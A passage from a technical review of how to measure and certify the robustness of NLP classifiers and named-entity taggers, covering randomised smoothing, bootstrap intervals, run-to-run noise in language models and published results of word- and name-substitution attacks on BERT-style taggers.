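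Yang and colleagues did this for classifiers on 200 texts per data set. On one-sentence reviews, BERT's label stayed the same under every possible one-word replacement in 80 per cent of texts, every combination of up to two in 60 per cent, up to three in 43.5 per cent and up to four in 32.5 per cent. The time needed rises quickly with text length. Proving that three replacements could not change a long review's label took an average of 6,448 seconds, or about 1 hour and 47 minutes.

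The best search, which could replace a quarter of the words (about five in a typical one-sentence review), found no harmful change in 35 per cent of texts. That is close to the 32.5 per cent proved safe against four replacements, so the search probably missed few harmful changes, although the samples differed. TextFooler found none in 66 per cent of texts, so it must have missed many. When versions were sampled at random, 91 per cent of one-sentence reviews kept the right label in more than nine in ten versions. A report could therefore truthfully describe the same BERT model as 91, 35 or 32.5 per cent robust, depending on the method.

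For larger sets of allowed inputs, some methods work through the network layer by layer and calculate a range that contains every value each number could take. If the final ranges show that the correct label always scores highest, no allowed change can flip it. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no allowed change would flip the label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) review such methods in *NLP Verification* and say that the fastest kind usually cannot prove anything useful for networks with more than about ten layers. They also point out that many of these proofs cover a region of word or sentence vectors, most of which correspond to no real sentence. A proof for a small region may therefore cover hardly any text that somebody might write.

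### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. It builds a new classifier from the old one by majority vote over random versions of the input, and proves something about the vote. *Text-CRS* (2023) lists its main advantages as working with any classifier and scaling to large models. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, apply it to synonyms in four steps:

1. For each word, they list the synonyms that an attacker may use and a larger pool of up to 100 related words for the random versions.
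2. They create random versions of the text by replacing every word with one drawn from its pool, which includes the word itself.
3. They run the classifier on these versions, and the most frequent label becomes the smoothed classifier's answer.
4. They calculate how far any permitted substitution could shift the votes, and issue a certificate if the winning label would still win.

The last step works because a word and its synonym have similar pools. Suppose the pools of "bought" and "purchased" have 90 of their 100 words in common. The random versions of the two sentences can then be paired so that 90 per cent of the pairs are identical texts, and identical texts get identical votes. Replacing "bought" with "purchased" can therefore change any label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker may replace R words, and q₁ to q_R are the smallest overlaps in the sentence,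 the largest possible shift is

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

The winner could lose Q and the runner-up could gain Q, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2Q. Suppose the winner has 0.85 of the vote and the runner-up has 0.10, a lead of 0.75, and every overlap is 0.9. If four words are replaced, 2Q is 0.69 and the certificate holds. If five are replaced, 2Q is 0.82, so the certificate fails, although the label may still be safe.

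The vote shares are estimated from random samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. Casadio and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues used 5,000 samples and an error probability of 1 per cent. On long film reviews, the smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent, which is the share of texts it labelled correctly and whose label no permitted substitution could change. Ordinary BERT was right on 91 per cent of unchanged reviews but on only 20.1 per cent after an attack.

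The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to ordinary BERT, and the smoothed classifier has to run the model many times for each text. Certified accuracy also depends on the pool size. With a smaller network on the same reviews, it was 65.6 per cent for pools of 20 words, 81.2 per cent for pools of 100, and 65.1 per cent for pools of 1,000. Large pools make the vote harder to shift but turn the random versions into poor text. Accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 88.5 per cent with the smallest pools to 67.5 per cent with the largest.

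A tagger could choose each token's label by the same kind of vote, but randomly replacing a name can change its correct label. If the pool for "Munich" included "Bayern", some random versions would be about a football club. Leaving names out of the random replacement would solve this, but the certificate would then cover only changes to the context. Voting on each token separately could also produce an invalid tag sequence, such as I-PER straight after O.

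### Certifying many labels at once

Smoothing each token's label gives one certificate per token. Counting the certified tokens gives a valid but pessimistic guarantee, because it again averages worst cases that may each come from a different changed text. A collective certificate instead gives a minimum number of labels that stay the same under any single changed text.

Suppose a 50-word passage contains ten evenly spaced one-word names, and the tagger reads only the word it is labelling and the two words on either side. Each name's label then depends on five words, and no two names share any of them. Suppose also that each label is certified against one replaced word but not two, and that an attacker may replace any three words in the passage. Checking each name separately guarantees nothing, because no label is certified against three replacements. But flipping a label takes at least two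 replacements among that name's five words, so three replacements can flip at most one label, and at least nine stay the same.

Schuchardt and colleagues turn this argument into an optimisation problem. Let pₙ be the smallest number of changes for which label n has no certificate, and let ψₙd be 1 if label n depends on word d and 0 otherwise. The attacker makes b_d changes to word d, at most B in total, and tₙ may be 1 only if enough of the changes fall where label n depends on them:

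maximise Σₙ tₙ subject to Σ_d ψₙd b_d ≥ pₙ tₙ for every n, and Σ_d b_d ≤ B

Subtracting this maximum from the total number of labels gives how many labels are guaranteed to stay the same. In the example, pₙ is 2 and B is 3, so the maximum is 1. An exact solution can take too long for large inputs, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions in place of whole numbers, which can weaken the guarantee but never make it false.

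Their experiments classify nodes in graphs, mostly scientific papers linked by citations. On the Citeseer data set, replacing the separate count with the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. This average gives weight to large numbers of changes at which only some labels have a guarantee, so it does not mean that all labels stay the same under 351 changes.

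The collective certificate's advantage comes entirely from locality, meaning that each label depends on only part of the input. If every label depends on every word, as is formally the case for BERT, each change counts against all the labels, and the collective certificate guarantees no more than the number of labels certified separately. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* extends the idea to models in which each label depends on the whole input but mainly on part of it. For each label, the method adds little noise to the parts that matter most and more noise elsewhere. The resulting certificates tolerate larger changes in the noisier parts, so an attacker again has to choose where to make a limited number of changes.

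In one test on labelling the pixels of photographs, counting the separate certificates gave guarantees only for disturbances up to size 0.45, while combining the same certificates gave them up to 1.15. However, the method needed 15 different noise settings and a separate set of samples for each. Ordinary smoothing mostly did better when it could use the same total number of samples.

BERT taggers might suit this method, because Dirkson and colleagues found that the most damaging words were usually within a word or two of the entity. They found exceptions, especially in long lists, where distant words mattered. A 20-token sentence could need up to 20 noise settings, although neighbouring tokens could share one.

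Nobody appears to have published such a certificate for a part-of-speech tagger or an NER model. Schuchardt and colleagues report no experiment on either task, and the later method's experiments are on images and graphs. Casadio and colleagues list 11 data sets from earlier work on text, none of which is for tagging. Newer methods cover more kinds of change and larger models, but still certify one label per text. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers added and deleted words as well as replaced ones, *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models used as classifiers, and *S-GBT* (2026) covers synonym substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) states that its method does not directly apply to labelling individual words.

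Two related results come closer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies a collective certificate to individual token predictions, but it protects against tampering with the training data, not with the input. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies models that read a word from a picture and output a sequence of characters. For two models that predict the characters one after another, the share of certified words dropped sharply beyond nine characters, because imprecision in the calculation builds up at each step. The share fell less for a third model, which predicts all the characters in parallel. A BERT tagger also labels its tokens in parallel, so it may be easier to certify than a large language model that writes out a list of names.

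## Telling a real difference from chance and comparing models fairly

Drawing more altered versions of one text makes the estimate for that text more precise, as Hoeffding's bound showed, but gives no information about other texts. The score for a whole test set also depends on which sentences it contains. Scores can also vary by chance because some models label the same text differently on different days, and because training starts from random numbers. Even a difference too large to be due to chance can mislead if the two models' scores cover different entities.

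### Uncertainty from the choice of sentences

Suppose a change flips at least one label in 10 of 100 test sentences. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the share among all sentences of that kind. If p is the observed share, n is the number of sentences and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If 10 of 100 sentences have a flip, the interval for the true share runs from 5.5 to 17.4 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 have one, it runs from 8.3 to 12.0 per cent. If none of 100 has one, the true share could still be as high as 3.7 per cent.

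The n in this formula has to be the number of sentences, because tokens in the same sentence share a perturbation and tend to flip together. Suppose each of the 100 sentences has 20 tokens, and five tokens flip in each of the 10 unstable ones. The flip rate is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5 per cent. Treating the 2,000 tokens as independent gives an interval of 1.9 to 3.3 per cent. But a quarter of the tokens flip in every unstable sentence, so the flip rate is a quarter of the share of unstable sentences. The correct interval is therefore a quarter of the sentence interval, or 1.4 to 4.4 per cent, which is about twice as wide as the token interval.

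Real sentences vary in how many flips they have, and entity-level F1 has no simple formula of this kind. The bootstrap handles both by drawing new test sets from the old one. To compare two taggers on n sentences, the experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run both taggers on the same originals and the same altered versions, and store each sentence's counts (comparisons, flips, and the entity counts needed for F1).
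2. Draw n sentences at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each drawn sentence brings all its altered versions and both taggers' results.
3. Add up the counts, calculate each tagger's score, and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. What remains is the 95 per cent interval for the difference.

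A bootstrap is "paired" when each draw uses the same sentences for both taggers, and pairing can change the conclusion. Suppose tagger A is unstable on 10 of 100 sentences and tagger B on 17. Their separate Wilson intervals overlap heavily (5.5 to 17.4 and 10.9 to 25.5 per cent). If nine of A's ten unstable sentences are also unstable for B, the paired interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 13 percentage points, so B is probably less stable. If only two sentences are unstable for both, the interval is roughly −2 to 16, and the difference could be chance. *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of medical fact-checking, explains that pairing matters because errors common to both systems cancel within each draw.

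Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow most of this procedure in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They study text classifiers and count a flip when a different word becomes the most important one for the model's decision. They gave six models the same altered texts, had the language models always choose the most probable output, and resampled pairs of original and altered texts 10,000 times. Nearly half of the explanations flipped for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for four larger language models.

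Their intervals are probably too narrow. For BERT on long film reviews, they report a flip rate of 59.0 per cent with an interval of 57.4 to 60.7. An interval that wide would be right for 3,600 independent cases, but these cases are 18 altered versions of each of 200 reviews. If all 18 versions of a review always flipped together, the interval would be about 52 to 66 per cent. The true width is between these two, and they could have estimated it by resampling whole reviews. BERT's gap to the larger models is far too big for this to matter, but the gap between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B on the same reviews (16.8 against 18.9 per cent) is much less certain.

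If the experimenter replaces a name throughout a document, as in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, all the sentences that mention it depend on one random choice, so the unit to resample is the document rather than the sentence. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), on finding Bengali expressions that refer to the same thing, resamples its 71 test documents and corrects for the number of comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. Without such a correction, a study that compared two equally stable taggers on 20 kinds of change would find one "significant" difference on average.

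In *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, Bestgen (2022) argues for reporting the confidence interval rather than only whether a difference is significant, because the interval also shows how large one model's advantage might be. With enough sentences, a difference of 0.2 points can be statistically significant but too small to be useful.

### The noise floor

A bootstrap over sentences treats the stored labels as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much a model's output varies between runs. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a new method for classifying texts with a large language model gained 1.2 points on each of two datasets, and both gains were significant under the bootstrap. But an independent run gave figures up to 1.8 points away from the main results, only because the classifier's output varied.

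The noise floor is the flip rate when the same unchanged input is run twice. It should be zero for a language model at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, but it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Because computers round, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busier.

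Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of navigation questions, but for 50 per cent of college mathematics questions. A small Llama model run on the researchers' own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, gave the same output every time.

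Later measurements vary just as widely:

- GPT-4o extracted information from veterinary records almost identically at temperature 0, with an average kappa of 0.98 between runs, according to *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*. Human readers agreed with one another less, at 0.8.
- Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, predicted the results of a depression questionnaire for 2,258 students. Repeated calls gave inconsistent answers for 23.6 per cent of students with a GPT model and 1.5 per cent with Gemini. Temperature 0 did not clearly cure the GPT model in a smaller test.
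- In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 made identical predictions in three runs with fixed seeds, while Gemini 2.0 Flash varied slightly.
- *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* still found variation in newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with fixed prompts and the lowest temperature.

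Yao, Nédellec and colleagues (2026) made the closest of these measurements to NER in *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction*. They asked four language models to list the entities, and the relations between them, in documents about plant diseases, five times per document at temperature 0.2. Average agreement on the relations ranged from a kappa of 0.26 for Qwen3 to 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini. These values are low partly because the scoring covers only relations that at least one run produced and treats two wordings of the same name as different. More consistent documents were only slightly more accurate, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.30, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

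Experimenters therefore have to measure the noise floor with their own model, prompt and texts, rather than copy it from another study. This requires running each original at least twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) does this for free text at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs for GPT-4o-mini was 0.24 when the input was repeated exactly and 0.57 when it was altered. For a small Llama model, the figures were 0.09 and 0.27. Some of the variation seen with altered inputs would therefore have occurred without the alterations.

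A flip rate should be compared with the rate at which pairs of runs disagree, because a flip also compares two outputs. Atil and colleagues' agreement rate instead requires ten outputs to match. If one run in ten gives a different label, the item fails their test, but only 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 20 per cent.

Simply subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can go wrong, as a short calculation shows. Let pⱼ be the probability that a run on the original text gives a token label j, and qⱼ the same probability for the altered text. If the runs are independent, then

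noise floor on the original: ν = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

flip rate: F = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ

Suppose a model labels "Siemens" an organisation in 60 per cent of runs and a location in 40 per cent, and a change makes it choose organisation every time. Then ν is 0.48 and F is 0.40. The flip rate is below the noise floor, although the change clearly affected the model. Running the altered text twice as well gives its own noise floor, ν′, which is 0 here. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors gives

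F − (ν + ν′)/2 = ½ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

This value is 0.16 in the example. Apart from sampling error, it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the change did not affect the label probabilities. The experimenter can calculate it for each sentence and bootstrap it like any other score. The original and altered texts should also be mixed in one random order. If all the originals run on Monday and all the altered texts on Tuesday, a busier server or an unannounced update to the model will look like an effect of the typos.

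Noise affects some tokens much more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that output token probabilities varied noticeably between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all near 0 or 1. Chance flips should therefore be most common where the top labels are nearly tied, which is also where perturbations flip labels most easily.

Results from a single model call per text include random variation, but one call can't show how large it is. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), which compares language models on ambiguous names, made only one call per text, arguing that several would add random variation and make the comparison unfair. It acknowledges that the differences it found could partly reflect sampling. Lowering the temperature can reduce this variation, but some models don't allow it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* reports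 that OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1.0 for the reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini.

### Training seeds

A fine-tuned BERT tagger on the experimenter's own machine normally gives the same labels each time it runs on the same input, so its noise floor is close to zero. Its flip rate still depends on the training seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa as a text classifier with ten seeds on the same data. On one dataset, average accuracy was 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. On another, the standard deviation was 0.022.

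Two models can have similar accuracy but assign different labels. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both reach 60 per cent accuracy but agree on only 20 per cent of the items. With two possible labels, that is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

Showing that one kind of tagger is more stable than another requires several copies of each, trained with different seeds. If flip rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds and there are five copies of each kind, a difference of less than about 3 points could be due to random variation in training alone. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages over seeds within each bootstrap draw, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves uncertainty about seeds out of the interval. Resampling the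 seeds as well would include that uncertainty, though only roughly with five seeds.

Disagreement between seeds should not be subtracted from the flip rate as if it were a noise floor, because someone who uses one trained tagger never sees the labels that a tagger trained with another seed would have given.

### When two rates cover different entities

Suppose two taggers meet the same 100 entities, before and after the same change, and the change corrects no mistakes.

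| Model | Right before | Lost | Loss rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72 |
| B | 60 | 9 | 15% | 51 |

B has the lower loss rate, but A still gets 21 more entities right. The denominator of the loss rate is the number of entities a model got right at the start, and the two models got different sets right. A's set probably includes harder names, on which its margins were small. The attack success rate has the same problem because it uses the same denominator.

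One remedy is to score only the entities that both models labelled correctly in the original text. Suppose A got all of B's 60 entities right, plus 30 others, and then lost 6 of the shared entities and 12 of the others. A's loss rate on the shared entities is 10 per cent and B's is 15, which reverses the ranking given by the totals. But if A lost 12 of the shared entities and 6 of the others, its loss rate on the shared ones is 20 per cent, and B is more stable on them. The totals in the table fit both cases, so a study has to publish the shared counts. The method's weakness is that the least accurate model largely determines which entities are scored. Adding a third, poor model could remove most of the difficult entities from the comparison.

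The other remedy is to report F1 before and after the change. If each model reports 100 entities both times, A's F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and B's from 0.60 to 0.51. Judged by the drop alone, B would again look better, because its F1 falls by 0.09 and A's by 0.18. Someone choosing a tagger for misspelt text needs the F1 after the change, which is higher for A, while someone studying whether a training method makes labels steadier needs the shared entities. A comparison should include both, since they take little space.

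In the extreme case, a tagger labels every token O and so never changes a label. Its loss rate is 0/0 because it reports no names, and a script that records this as 0 would rank this useless tagger first. Making a working tagger report only the names it is most confident about is also likely to lower its loss rate, because the doubtful names no longer count in the denominator, but the tagger then finds fewer names.

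### Changes that are not always possible

The denominator can also differ between perturbations when the model stays the same. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for phishing emails, which try to trick people by posing as a trusted sender. A BERT-based NER model finds the phrases that state who the sender claims to be and what the reader should do. A second step checks whether the sender's address belongs to the claimed organisation. To test the NER model, they altered a set of 385 emails.

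| Attack on the claimed sender | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 89% | 87% |
| Deleted letters | 91% | 92% |
| Replaced letters | 94% | 94% |
| Switched letters | 90% | 91% |
| Repeated letters | 92% | 92% |

The model and the test emails are the same in every row, but the rate before any attack ranges from 89 to 94 per cent because Liu and colleagues calculated it only over cases where the attack was feasible. The attack that inserts words, for example, is feasible only when there is a meaningful word to insert. Each row compares before and after fairly, but the last column cannot be used to compare one row with another. Recognition appears to be 7 points lower after inserting words than after replacing letters, but 5 of those points were there before the attack.

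The changes within rows are also small. If each rate came from about 385 cases, it would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the rises after letters were deleted or switched. A confidence interval for the paired difference would show whether chance could also explain the 2-point fall. The good results for altered letters are less surprising because the training data included sender names with similar alterations.

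Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, planned to alter up to 95 per cent of the words in a text, but could find synonyms for only 16.2 per cent of words in one dataset and 18.4 per cent in another. They report that replacing words with synonyms did less harm than most other changes, which may be partly because fewer words changed.

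When some attacks are not possible on every case, a study can compare them fairly by using only the cases where all of them are possible. It can also report two rates for each attack, one over the cases where it is possible and one over all cases, counting the rest as unchanged. The first rate estimates how much harm the change does when it is made, and the second estimates how much it would do across the whole test set.

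### What a report must state

*A review for navigating the trade-offs*, on extracting medical information with language models, found that a fixed seed did not guarantee the same output. It recommends fixing the model version and logging prompts, settings and times. For a stability test, another group would need at least the following:

- the dataset and its version, the tagging scheme, and the number of sentences, tokens and entities
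- the altered texts themselves, or the program, version, settings and seed that produced them
- how often each change was possible, how much text it altered, who checked the correct labels, and how many cases the experimenter dropped or relabelled
- the exact model version, with the number of training seeds for a fine-tuned tagger, or the full prompt, temperature and dates of the calls for a language model
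- the rules for matching tokens and turning output into labels, and the number of answers that no program could read
- the formula and denominator of every score, with raw counts and with F1 before and after the change
- the noise floor, and the number of repeats behind it
- the unit and number of bootstrap draws, the intervals, and the number of comparisons made, including those that showed nothing

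## What has been found in fine-tuned taggers

A fine-tuned tagger is a general language model, such as BERT, that developers have trained further on sentences with correct labels. Most of the results below date from 2020 to 2023, so they cover BERT, its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the recurrent networks still common then. The usual test data are CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5.0, a larger collection of news, conversations and web text with 18 entity types. F1 scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

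### New names in the same sentences

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, tested the English taggers of three software libraries (spaCy, Stanza and Spark NLP) on OntoNotes. They made six copies of the test set, each with new names for one type of entity and no other change. Five used random names from the program Faker, and one replaced every person's name with "Dodo". The taggers had an F1 between 88.6 and 89.1 on the original test set. The table gives the smallest and largest drop in F1 among the three taggers.

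| New names | F1 points lost over all types | F1 points lost on the replaced type |
|---|---|---|
| "Dodo" for every person | 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.3 to 10.1 |
| American persons | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 5.1 |
| Indian persons | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| Indian women | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Thai women | 2.4 to 3.4 | 9.9 to 12.5 |
| Irish places | 6.6 to 8.0 | 22.1 to 26.8 |

New person names lowered the overall score by at most about 3 points, but that score covers 18 entity types, so it understates the loss on persons. American and Indian names did little harm even on persons alone, so a tagger can recognise a name that is not familiar. Thai names did about four times as much harm.

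The taggers did far worse on places than on persons. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that the taggers had memorised more of the place names, because 75.7 per cent of the words in the original place names also occurred in the training data, against 61.2 per cent for persons. The replacement method may also explain part of the loss. The places in OntoNotes include countries, but every new name came from Ireland. One test sentence mentions "Russia's backing" of a politician, which suits a country much better than a town such as Galway. An experiment that replaced countries only with countries would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

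*RockNER* reports much larger losses on OntoNotes. It replaces each name with another from the same narrow class in Wikidata, a public database. For example, Bari can replace Beijing because Wikidata lists both as big cities. When only the names were changed, F1 fell from 92.4 to 63.4 for a RoBERTa tagger, the best of the six tested, and from 84.6 to 40.5 for a recurrent network without pre-training, the weakest.

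Except for persons, the program kept a new name only if the tested taggers mislabelled it when given it without a sentence. The experiment therefore measures how often context helps a tagger correctly label a name it would otherwise get wrong, rather than how much performance drops with a random new name.

*RockNER* also shows what kinds of errors the changes cause. When both names and context words changed, the share of names to which RoBERTa gave the wrong type rose from 4.5 to 14.3 per cent, and the share it missed rose from 7.1 to 10.8 per cent. The paper also gives figures of 86.4 and 62.3 per cent, which are probably the shares of names RoBERTa got entirely right. If so, the remaining 2.0 and 12.6 per cent are mostly names with wrong boundaries. Boundary errors would then account for 10.6 points of the 24.1-point drop in names it got entirely right, slightly more than the 9.8 points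 from wrong types. The paper attributes most of the new errors to type because it counts missed names as type errors too.

Type errors increased most between political places, such as countries and cities, and other locations, such as mountain ranges. CoNLL-2003 puts both in one class, so a tagger trained on it cannot make this mistake. The same change to a sentence can therefore look more harmful on OntoNotes than on CoNLL-2003.

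Srinivasan and Vajjala tested how taggers handle changed names in English, German and Hindi. One method shuffled the names of each type among the sentences of the test set, and another replaced the names of people and locations with names generated by Faker. The table shows F1 for each data set, as a range where they tested three taggers. MultiCoNER contains Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries.

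| Data set | Original | Shuffled names | Faker names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL-2003 | 91 to 92 | 87 to 89 | 84 to 86 |
| English MultiCoNER | 81 | 76 | 79 |
| English WNUT-17 | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| German CoNLL-2003 | 83 to 85 | 78 to 82 | 81 to 85 |
| German MultiCoNER | 70 | 58 | 55 |
| Hindi MultiCoNER | 62 | 55 | 61 |

The kind of text seems to matter at least as much as the language. German taggers lost at most 5 points on news but up to 15 on MultiCoNER. On WNUT-17, F1 rose. Faker's names may be easier than the originals, but shuffling the original names raised F1 almost as much, so chance may also explain some of the rise.

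Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, went further and replaced names with names of a different type. If "London" replaces "Alice", the label is still supposed to be person, because the context describes a person. All four taggers lost a lot of F1 on all five data sets, and Flair lost the least. Das and Paik conclude that the taggers make too little use of context. But many readers would also take "London" for the city unless the sentence clearly ruled it out, so the replacement does not reliably preserve the correct label. The results do show that a familiar name often outweighs the context when the two conflict.

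### One random name and the worst of fifty

Dirkson and colleagues' search, described earlier, made BERT mislabel 97.5 per cent of the entities sampled from CoNLL-2003. This is consistent with the small losses from random names, because the search could try up to 50 names for each entity and needed only one that caused an error.

Together, the two kinds of result also indicate how the failures are distributed. Suppose that random names fail in 10 per cent of cases. If every sentence failed with a tenth of the names, a search that tried 50 names would almost always find a failure. If a tenth of the sentences failed with every name and the rest with none, the search would find a failure in only 10 per cent of sentences, however many names it tried. The search succeeded almost every time, which suggests that almost every sentence has some name that the tagger gets wrong, although most names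 work. This inference is rough because the studies used different taggers and data, and some of the names that BERT got wrong did not suit their sentences.

### New words around the same names

Srinivasan and Vajjala also tested changes to the context without any search. They hid up to three randomly chosen words per sentence, none of them part of a name, and used a language model to fill the gaps. F1 fell from 91–92 to 84–85 on English CoNLL-2003, from 70 to 53 on German MultiCoNER, and from 62 to 52 on Hindi. On all three data sets, it fell further than when the names were shuffled.

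Some of that loss may come from wrong labels rather than from the taggers. The method labels every new word O, but the language model sometimes fills a gap with a name. The same problem affects the paraphrases, which reduced F1 on English CoNLL-2003 to between 72 and 80. Those scores also come from only 399 sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

In *RockNER*, unusual context words lowered the six taggers' scores by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The program that chose these words tested several new versions of each sentence on the weakest tagger and picked one that made it do worse. This mild search may be why the weakest tagger also lost the most.

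Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, ran full searches against a BERT tagger. They selected 256 CoNLL-2003 samples on which the tagger had an F1 of 98. An attack succeeded if at least one entity in the sample got a wrong label, but a switch between B and I of the same type did not count. Each attack had up to 120 seconds and 512 runs of the tagger. When the names were left unchanged, BERT-Attack, which replaces words with a language model's suggestions, succeeded on 44 per cent of the samples. CLARE, which can also insert words, succeeded on 37 per cent, and a program that paraphrases whole sentences succeeded on 18 per cent.

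This definition of success does not count false entities, although BERT-Attack produced many. After the attack, recall was 88 per cent but precision was only 72 per cent. The paper calls the second figure accuracy, but its F1 scores fit only if it is precision. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of reported entities to real ones, here 0.88/0.72, or 1.22, so the tagger reported about 22 per cent more entities than the text contained.

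Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, estimate how much each word contributes to a BERT tagger's output and replace those that contribute most. On CoNLL-2003, the attack succeeded on 36 per cent of sentences with one replacement, 45 per cent with up to two and 54 per cent with up to three. They compare the last figure with BERT-Attack's 44 per cent at a similar rate of modification. But the comparison favours their method because it can replace words in names, which BERT-Attack could not do in the SeqAttack experiments.

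Choosing the words at random lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 points on CoNLL-2003 and 10 on OntoNotes. Taggers are evidently sensitive to many different words, so an attacker does not need to find the most important one.

### Inserting part of a name

*Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) presents ViBA, a method that changes a sentence by inserting one word. ViBA copies the first or last word of a name and tries it at different positions elsewhere in the sentence. In one example, a tagger stopped recognising "Paul Fischer" as a person after "Fischer" was added at the start of the sentence. To avoid creating a new name, ViBA keeps the inserted word at least two words away from any existing entity.

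The abstract gives success rates of 70 to 90 per cent, but the full results range more widely, from 55 to 73 per cent on English data and from 85 to 93 per cent on Chinese. An attack can succeed in either of two ways:

- The labels of the original words change, apart from those right next to the inserted word.
- The label of the inserted word changes when the original name is hidden from the tagger.

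A label change usually counts as a flip only if it affects one of the original words. The inserted word has no counterpart in the original sentence, and its correct label is often unclear. If "South" appears by itself in a sentence about South Korea, a reader might take it as short for the country. The reader has less reason to do so once "South Korea" is hidden, so a tagger that then changes the label of "South" may be right.

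For RoBERTa on English OntoNotes, ViBA succeeded on 70 per cent of sentences, but only 17.1 per cent of entities could be used to change the labels of the original words, while 52.6 per cent could be used to change the label of the inserted word. The figure for original words was higher on WNUT-17 (41 per cent) and on the two Chinese data sets (37.1 and 56.6 per cent). The figures for original words are better evidence of instability than the 70 per cent, which is not the share of sentences with a wrong label. They are still worst cases, because ViBA tries both ends of the name at every permitted position.

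### Spelling, scanning errors and capitals

Namysl and colleagues tested taggers on simulated scanning errors and on two published lists of misspellings. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the layers on top, so their taggers are not fully fine-tuned. The table shows F1 on English CoNLL-2003 for four ways of representing words. GloVe is a set of fixed word vectors, and ELMo is an older language model based on a recurrent network.

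| Word representation | Original text | Scanning errors | Misspellings, harsher list | Misspellings, milder list | Scanning errors, after training on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair and GloVe | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| BERT | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| ELMo | 92.2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 88.6 | 84.1 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 87.1 | 81.1 |

BERT lost the most from scanning errors (22.7 points), and Flair, which reads text character by character, lost the least (15.6). The choice of misspelling list mattered more than the choice of model. BERT lost 25 points with one list and 6 with the other, although both experiments replaced every word for which the list had a misspelling.

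Namysl and colleagues also grouped the words by their edit distance from the original. Training on noisy text reduced tagging errors at every distance. It even helped with words that were unchanged, probably because neighbouring words contained errors. Before this training, the tagger had particular trouble with misspelt locations and miscellaneous names.

Where a typo falls also matters. Simoncini and Spanakis used a program that makes up to five character edits per sample. It succeeded on 27 per cent of samples when it could not edit the names, and on 78 per cent when it could. Allowing 30 edits outside the names raised the 27 per cent success rate only to 30 per cent.

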